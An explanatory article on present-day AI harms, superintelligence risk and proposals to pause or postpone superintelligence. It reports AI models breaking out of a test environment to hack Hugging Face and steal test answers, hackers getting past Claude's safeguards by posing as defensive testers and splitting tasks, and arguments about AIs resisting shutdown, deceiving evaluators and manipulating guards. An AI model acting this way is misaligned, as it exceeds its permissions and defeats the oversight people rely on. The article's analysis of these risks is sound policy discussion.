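# Present-Day AI Problems, the Risks of Superintelligence, and Whether to Postpone It

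## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as reading a medical scan, translating a letter or writing other software. Some AI systems already do harm, for example by wrongly rejecting job applicants, giving dangerous advice to people in distress, or helping criminals break into networks. Many researchers, and the heads of several companies that build these systems, also fear that a future AI far more capable than people, called a superintelligence, could escape human control. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, the debate about what to do has moved from open letters into company policy and the US Congress.

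That argument involves two questions. The first is whether the problems of today's AI and the danger from superintelligence are the same problem at different scales or separate problems that happen to share a technology. The second is whether governments and companies should postpone superintelligence, and if so, for how long.

Answering one question does not settle the other. An engineer may think that an AI that cheats on a test and a superintelligence that seizes power have the same fault at different scales, and conclude that practice on the small version will fix the large one, so postponement is unnecessary. A colleague may accept the same premise but want to stop at once because nobody has fixed the small version. Someone who thinks the two problems are unrelated may also favour postponement, because lessons from today's systems would not apply to superintelligence.

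Public debate tends to treat the two questions as one. The signatories of a March 2023 open letter asked in successive sentences, in a passage that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. They proposed one remedy for all four concerns, a six-month halt to training more powerful systems. But a halt to training would not stop existing models from writing propaganda, and whether it helps with loss of control depends on what people do during the six months.

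### Four kinds of present-day problem

Present-day AI problems are harms and failures in AI systems already in use or being tested. They fall into four kinds, according to how the harm happens.

The oldest of these problems is the unfair or wrong decision about a person. In the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Workday denies discriminating, and the ruling did not decide whether it had. The company told the court that employers had turned down 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so even a slight bias in one product could affect more people than one biased recruiter could.

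AI can also hurt the person using it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death but has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

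In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm they intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

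The newest kind of problem comes from agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as writing and running code. An agent can break the limits its operators set even though nobody wanted it to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

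Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example among these cases, but the category has no sharp boundary. If the Raines' account is right, ChatGPT was also doing something OpenAI did not intend. Biased screening, on the other hand, may have nothing to do with a system's aims, because software that faithfully copies past hiring decisions also copies the prejudice in them. The question of whether present harms resemble the danger from superintelligence therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of harm.

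### Why "narrow AI" fits badly

For decades, researchers would have called nearly every working system "narrow AI", meaning a program for a single task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, by contrast, meant a then-hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The label "narrow" was reassuring because it implied that a system's failures would be confined to its one task. A bad credit model, for example, would lead to bad loans. On this view, open-ended dangers would come only from general intelligence and superintelligence, which were still in the future.

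The old description still roughly fits screening software, but it doesn't fit the agents of 2026. The hackers who misused Claude spied using Claude Code, a product that Anthropic sells to programmers. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released to customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a timeline of that spring and summer. It includes Anthropic's disclosures that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code and that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades.

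No list of tasks covers everything such a model can do or get wrong. But it is not superintelligent, because it still does some ordinary work worse than a competent employee would, so it falls between the old categories. A writer who still calls these systems narrow has answered the question of kind before looking at any evidence.

### What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. None exists yet. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of whether states could agree to hold back. They describe a system that greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all economically relevant domains", and add that there is no agreed definition, only one that is less controversial than the rest.

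Definitions of superintelligence differ on which tasks count, which humans to compare against and how large the margin must be. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban, describes a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Outperforming all humans is harder than outperforming a typical one. "All cognitive tasks" also includes consoling a friend or judging a poem, which a definition limited to economically relevant work might leave out.

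The margin matters most for policy. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, commented beside a signature to the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading labs are close to AI that can outdo the most gifted humans by almost any measure of intelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A ban that used Zhao's threshold could take effect soon, while one that used Wang's might not take effect until long after the danger had arrived.

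Definitions based on performance also leave out goals. A system could outperform people at every task and still have no goals beyond its current task. Whether it would have further goals is part of the dispute about risk. Defining superintelligence also doesn't establish that anyone can build it, and Roussel and colleagues include that uncertainty as a separate variable in their model.

Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence", a term nearly identical to "superintelligence", for artificial intelligence in general. On the 29th of that month President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence". Giella explains that under the order the new term covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based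 system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. Trump also gave the presidential science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep the old name.

Arguments about delay use the phrase in its original sense, which is given in *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used it that way when they proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), so they did not intend to outlaw software such as spam filters.

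### Postponing, pausing and pacing

Proposals for delay differ in what they would stop and in what would end the delay.

A long postponement is an enforced delay of superintelligence lasting decades, or until developers meet stated safety conditions. For example, the signatories of the October 2025 statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. They name no end date. They do not call for a prohibition on other AI, and the accompanying text begins with the health and prosperity that innovative AI tools may bring.

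A pause is a temporary stop to improving the most capable models. The March 2023 letter called for at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The minimum length of such a pause is fixed in advance, regardless of what anyone learns about safety during it.

Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, improvements in the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who set out a plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under such a plan, a company would keep building models but would take the time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that it is safe.

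People in the debate do not always distinguish these terms. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, in June 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are easiest to reconcile if the June proposal was for a mechanism to keep in reserve, with no plan to use it.

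Any of these measures would probably be enforced through compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI), because inspectors can track chips more easily than ideas.

Arguments about how long to delay use two more terms. A hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady 1 percent a year, the chance that the event happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 percent. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. When it is low, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

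The other two terms come from moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, an act matters for how it affects people who exist, not for whether it brings more people into existence. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be. Extinction is a disaster on both views, but on the impersonal view the loss includes everyone who might have lived afterwards, which can change how long a delay seems justified.

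### From 2003 to 2026

The argument about delay predates the systems it now concerns. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paper *Astronomical Waste*, which weighs the potential lives lost by delaying technology against the greater moral importance of avoiding extinction. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced a wide readership to the problem of controlling machines that outthink people.

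Unlike these two works, the March 2023 letter was a campaign. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it about a week after GPT-4 came out. Roussel and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. Two months after the letter, hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for any delay.

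On 22 October 2025 the institute issued another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a more lasting demand and drew a broader range of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatories.

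In 2026 the pressure began to come from inside the companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) gives the number as 1,324 in an entry for 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, arguing that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

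Within six weeks, some of the same people asked for more. Pachocki wrote in a post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sloan (2026) quoted the post in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September. On 12 September, Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models. By 14 September, the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

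By the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and none of those measures itself limits the speed of AI development. In early December, Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### Four views

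Some participants want governments to put present harms ahead of superintelligence in law, funding and attention. Others want to postpone superintelligence for decades, or until developers can meet stated safety conditions. A third group would let development continue for now, then slow it or briefly pause it as AI gets close to being dangerous. Opponents of delay would keep building at full speed and deal with the risks along the way.

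## The view that present harms should come first

Most people who would put present harms first object to the order of priorities, not to the claim that a superintelligence could be dangerous. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, takes long-term risks seriously. But it refuses to base the agenda on a hypothetical machine while capable systems already need rules. For them the issue is "whether we choose to govern the systems we are already building".

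Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made a similar case in the magazine Noema in July 2023. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, called extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. It said some research on the risk could continue, but that the risk did not belong beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. A 2025 Brookings commentary, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, concedes more. It accepts that building generally intelligent machines before anyone has made progress on misalignment would be "extremely risky", but advises policymakers to spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent problems because it expects such machines to be far off.

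Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and institutions slowly adjust. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) explains that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so society can intervene at many points however fast the laboratories move. Narayanan and Kapoor most expect the kinds of harm that earlier technologies also brought, such as entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality and concentrated power.

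### Why its holders discount the larger danger

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further observation could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today can show whether one will start. They argue that catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid because it rests on assumptions about future systems that research could confirm or refute.

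The distinction is useful, but it does not make the risk smaller. Astronomers could track YR4 years before it was due. Nobody has shown that researchers can make a comparable measurement of a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

Loi and colleagues object to the calculation behind the fear of extinction, in which some philosophers rank risks by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. By this method, if extinction would prevent a practically unlimited number of future lives, even a 1 percent chance of it outweighs anything that affects only people now, including violations of their rights. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation gives the same answer whatever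 the evidence.

They are right about the infinite version, but the worry doesn't depend on infinite stakes. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, as Hoes and Gilardi note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). If the outcome were extinction, 5 percent of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would be 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. A critic therefore has to dispute the 5 percent. Loi and colleagues do, pointing out that it is a collection of personal judgements, not an observed frequency like the results of coin flips. But "extremely unlikely" is a personal judgement too, and an estimate with no grounding can be too high or too low.

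### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in the scholarly reply *Big bang, low bar*. A few weeks later, Richards and colleagues described how talk of doomsday could draw attention away from present risks. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also objects to who sets the priorities, arguing that wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk while misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

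Loi and colleagues suspect that AI companies find extinction risk a convenient subject, because funding research on it makes them look responsible without putting revenue at risk. If AI stays controllable, the companies keep making profits, and if everyone dies, profits no longer matter. But rules that held the companies accountable for their current products would cost them money.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 and 2025 appeals for delay.) In this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while pressing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. It holds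 that these effects then draw attention away from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction causes these effects. The arrival of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. Talk of extinction also hasn't stopped politicians from acting on present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers also question whether attention is a fixed sum, since worry about one danger of a technology may spread to its other dangers.

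Hoes and Gilardi tested that last point in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the US and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants in the treatment groups each read five news headlines, with the articles' opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In the third experiment, everyone rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

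The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rating for the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

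Five headlines in a survey are a weak dose compared with years of news coverage. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Swoboda and colleagues lean on a review from December 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp. It drew on five kinds of evidence:

- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.
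- Google searches for 14 topics, advocates and organisations connected with present harms mostly showed no clear effect from interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright seemed to suffer, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to gain.
- Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders, went on giving money to groups that work on present harms.
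- A comparison with environmentalism, where climate change might have crowded out concern for air pollution or lost habitats, settled nothing.

The reviewer admitted that the statistical model behind the search results was inaccurate, and that the foundations might have chosen some of the grants before existential risk became news. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was evidence against the review's conclusion, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The review also covers less than a year, and that period ended long before people inside the companies began pressing to slow AI.

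Narayanan once made the distraction argument, but in a 2025 post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument." He rejected it as a claim about both individual opinion and the coalitions that lobby on AI policy. Those coalitions, he said, had often benefited from each other's efforts even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

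Neither the experiments nor the review measured how legislators and their staff spend their time, or where research money would otherwise have gone. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the survey result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are affected. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of influence, but they offer no evidence that the money or the Senate's time would otherwise have gone to present harms, which they would need in order to show distraction. The evidence therefore counts against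 the argument as a claim about the public, but the claim about institutions remains untested.

### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Richards and colleagues ask what would have to happen before an AI could kill everyone. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably know this and want to keep people alive, unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. That would take a long time because robotics improves far more slowly than software, and people could stop the process at each stage. Someone would also have to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these stages checkpoints, and say that reaching one would be a reason to take existential risk more seriously.

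Narayanan and Kapoor similarly trust organisations to try a system on minor work before giving it anything important. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations would never let an AI that took instructions so literally make important decisions.

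Swoboda and colleagues think it matters greatly whether a checkpoint comes before or after someone builds a superintelligence, because afterwards people could no longer count on stopping it. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could make money in financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise, since they doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Richards and colleagues can't make that objection, because they grant superintelligence for the sake of argument. To stop a machine from manipulating its guards, they propose training people and building software, as companies already do against phishing emails. That would be a sensible defence against today's chatbots, but it is hard to see why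 it would work against a system that, by assumption, is better than people at almost everything.

The checkpoint before that is the decision to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and every capable developer then chooses not to build it. Models have repeatedly shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading lab joined the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter.

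People also have to hear about the warning signs. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI cites a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the risks of underreporting incidents. AI models also sometimes gain access that nobody gave them, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, whatever that incident implies about superintelligence.

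One weakness of trying a system on small jobs first is that it might behave well only while people are testing it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have several advantages, including the ability to examine a model's internal workings and to use other AI systems to detect deception. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep an AI with the wrong aims safe by controlling it.

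Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. The same is presumably true of an agent that acts against its operators. Slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and law firms, but it gives little protection against a break-in.

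### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. These limits include licences for building models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Their main objection is that restriction gains little time. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its core techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months. A country that relied on restriction alone would be vulnerable as soon as someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

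Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience has worked before. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. They also used automated tools to find flaws on a scale no human could match, even though attackers could download the same tools. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

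They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions, which act on harms that governments anticipate but have not seen, restrict people other than those who would do the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed has at least the first of these features but not the last, since Congress would have to pass it.

The point about months applies best to the spread of abilities that already exist. If a company has built a dangerous model, others may soon copy it. A postponement is meant to keep anyone from building such a model. Rivals would still catch up with the best existing systems, and a government would still have to stop them from going further, which may be impossible. But we can't infer how quickly rivals would advance on their own from how quickly they copy a leader. Even a few months may be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see value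 in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time to prepare.

A harder problem is that the internet's defenders learned from attacks they had survived, whereas humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of resilience includes making harm less likely as well as limiting the damage, so hardened power grids and laboratories might stop both criminals and a rogue AI. But they might not stop an AI far cleverer than the people who hardened them.

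According to a related argument, AI can destroy humanity only with the help of human failings such as carelessness and malice. Since society has good reasons to work on those failings anyway, the argument goes, it needn't spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that society may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. If every route to disaster counts as a human failing, the claim becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

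Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have also done little to build resilience. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and fixing this requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government does not do well. They warn that if it fails to improve, it may have to fall back on the restrictions they oppose. Their case is therefore partly a recommendation that governments get better at building resilience, and someone who doubts that they will do so in time may reasonably want the restrictions as well.

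### Where the two concerns share remedies and where they compete

Many measures would serve both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, requirements to report harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, and say these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They had enough common ground with the *AI 2027* team to start work on a joint statement in 2025. A test before release can check a model for biased answers and for the ability to break out of its test environment.

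Incident reporting is a good example because the rules are still weak. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents. The Institute for Law & AI says this requirement has serious gaps, and that an event like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. People worried about a stolen database and people worried about loss of control would both want to know about such an event.

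Liability gives companies a reason to be careful with every product, because they must pay for the harm they cause. It works best when a court can trace an injury to its cause, as may be possible in a hiring case. No court could award damages after human extinction, so liability could address that danger only by discouraging reckless steps beforehand.

The camps do disagree over open-weight models. Many critics of present harms favour openness because it lets outsiders inspect AI and keeps a few companies from dominating the market. People who fear superintelligence worry that nobody could recall a dangerous system after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is unlikely to work here, because defending against a superintelligence calls for central control of AI, while defending against people who abuse AI calls for spreading power among more companies and regulators.

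Smaller conflicts concern how researchers spend their effort. Swoboda and colleagues observe that a developer worried about bias may spend money removing prejudice and abuse from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Richards and colleagues fear that requiring scientists to fill in questionnaires about existential risk would leave them less time to check whether their results hold up or their models amplify social biases.

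### What the view implies for postponement

Anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely will see a long postponement as addressing the wrong problem. Richards and colleagues used the idea of a halt to argue that people did not really believe in the danger. If superintelligence were a plausible threat to humanity's existence, they asked, "shouldn't we simply stop all AI research right now?" They suspected that most AI researchers would say no. That was a fair challenge in 2023, but it depended on readers finding any such halt absurd, and those who signed the October 2025 statement want to halt the development of superintelligence.

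Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for opposing drastic restrictions. They expect such restrictions to worsen inequality and concentrate power if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They do not oppose regulation in general. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

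AlgorithmWatch's position is more compatible with a ban on superintelligence than its tone suggests. Loi and colleagues complain that many people treat superintelligence as inevitable, when they should treat it as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others". A government that accepted this point could decide not to allow superintelligence, though their paper does not call for avoiding it.

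The Brookings commentary based its order of priorities on the assumption that there was "plenty of time". In July 2025 it claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Since then agents have taken over most of the coding at Anthropic and do a growing share of research at the leading labs. In an August 2026 essay (listed in *At a glance*), Narayanan and Kapoor still argued that agents can't do open-ended AI research, but that is a much narrower claim. Anyone who accepts the warning that general intelligence would be extremely risky without progress on misalignment, and no longer believes there is plenty of time, has a reason to favour delay.

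Other people want to slow AI because of its current effects on jobs, electricity supplies or the distribution of wealth. They don't need to believe in superintelligence, and they may also be easier to recruit. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise the public, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

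These people could join a campaign for delay, but they would not all want the same policy. A ban on superintelligence would still allow today's models to replace translators and customer service staff. A limit on compute might hold down electricity demand without affecting the software that employers already use. A licensing system that confined advanced AI to three or four approved companies could slow its development while making them richer.

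## The case for postponing superintelligence for decades

The people who want the longest delay mostly want it because they think a superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, though some critics of present-day AI would welcome a delay for the sake of jobs or electricity bills. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI, put their view in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four of their colleagues, sets out what a worldwide ban would require, gives the full text of a draft treaty and answers objections to it.

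In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They leave open whether people could build a safe one later, with better knowledge, so their argument supports waiting.

### Why the first failure could be the last

A system pursuing a goal will usually do worse at it if people switch it off or give it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. A weak system can't do much to stop people, but a superintelligence might outwit anyone who tried, so developers who discovered a fault in its aims might be unable to fix it. It would not have to hate people to kill them. Scher and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. An AI could kill people to keep them from building a rival AI, or people could die as a side effect of something else it was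 doing, much as wildlife dies when a builder clears a forest.

All this assumes that a superintelligence would have lasting goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies are deliberately training AI to complete long tasks despite obstacles, and that a system good at this will behave as though it wants the result, whatever is going on inside it. The spread of agents makes this easier to believe, though an agent can pursue one assignment persistently without having any goal that outlasts it.

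Developers also don't know how to choose an AI's goals. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well, but nobody can read a goal off the weights or put one in by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but humans came to like sweetness itself and invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. An AI might likewise acquire a goal that merely coincided with high scores in training. Developers could miss the mistake if the AI behaved well only when tested, which is called deceptive alignment.

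An essay in Persuasion calls superintelligence the ultimate principal-agent problem. Economists use that term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you can't fully check what they do. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved even much easier versions of this problem, since users can still talk models into giving forbidden answers and models still lie and cheat on tasks. People disagree about how much we can infer about a superintelligence from those failures.

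Not knowing what goals an AI will have is different from knowing that they will be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares try to get from the first to the second by arguing that very few of the goals a mind could have would be best served by keeping people alive and free, so goals that nobody chose would almost certainly leave humanity out. This treats training as close to a random draw. But developers train models on human writing and select for behaviour that people approve of, and some of this might carry over to the AI's goals. Scher and colleagues make the weaker claim that success is "far from guaranteed", and ask whether anyone should take the chance.

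### Why the stop would have to come early

Developers find out what a model can do mostly by training it and then testing it, so they can't tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one and stop just before it. Scher and colleagues therefore want the limit set well short of the danger. The first article of their draft forbids countries to build a superintelligence and also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards one.

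They give further reasons not to delay the pause. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection. The same is true of a model that could do most AI research, because it could find ways to get more out of fewer chips. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips, so inspectors would have more to find. Governments that come to see superintelligence as militarily valuable may also start building secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet.

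Ordinary arms control can be worthwhile even if it fails a few times. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same, yet most people still think it was worth having. But if a single superintelligence could end humanity, a ban that failed even once would have achieved only delay. This explains why the draft is so strict, and it also makes the standard for success very high.

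### What the draft agreement would stop and what it would allow

Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence for legal purposes as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the working rules limit how much computing goes into training. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic:

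- Training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.
- Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission.
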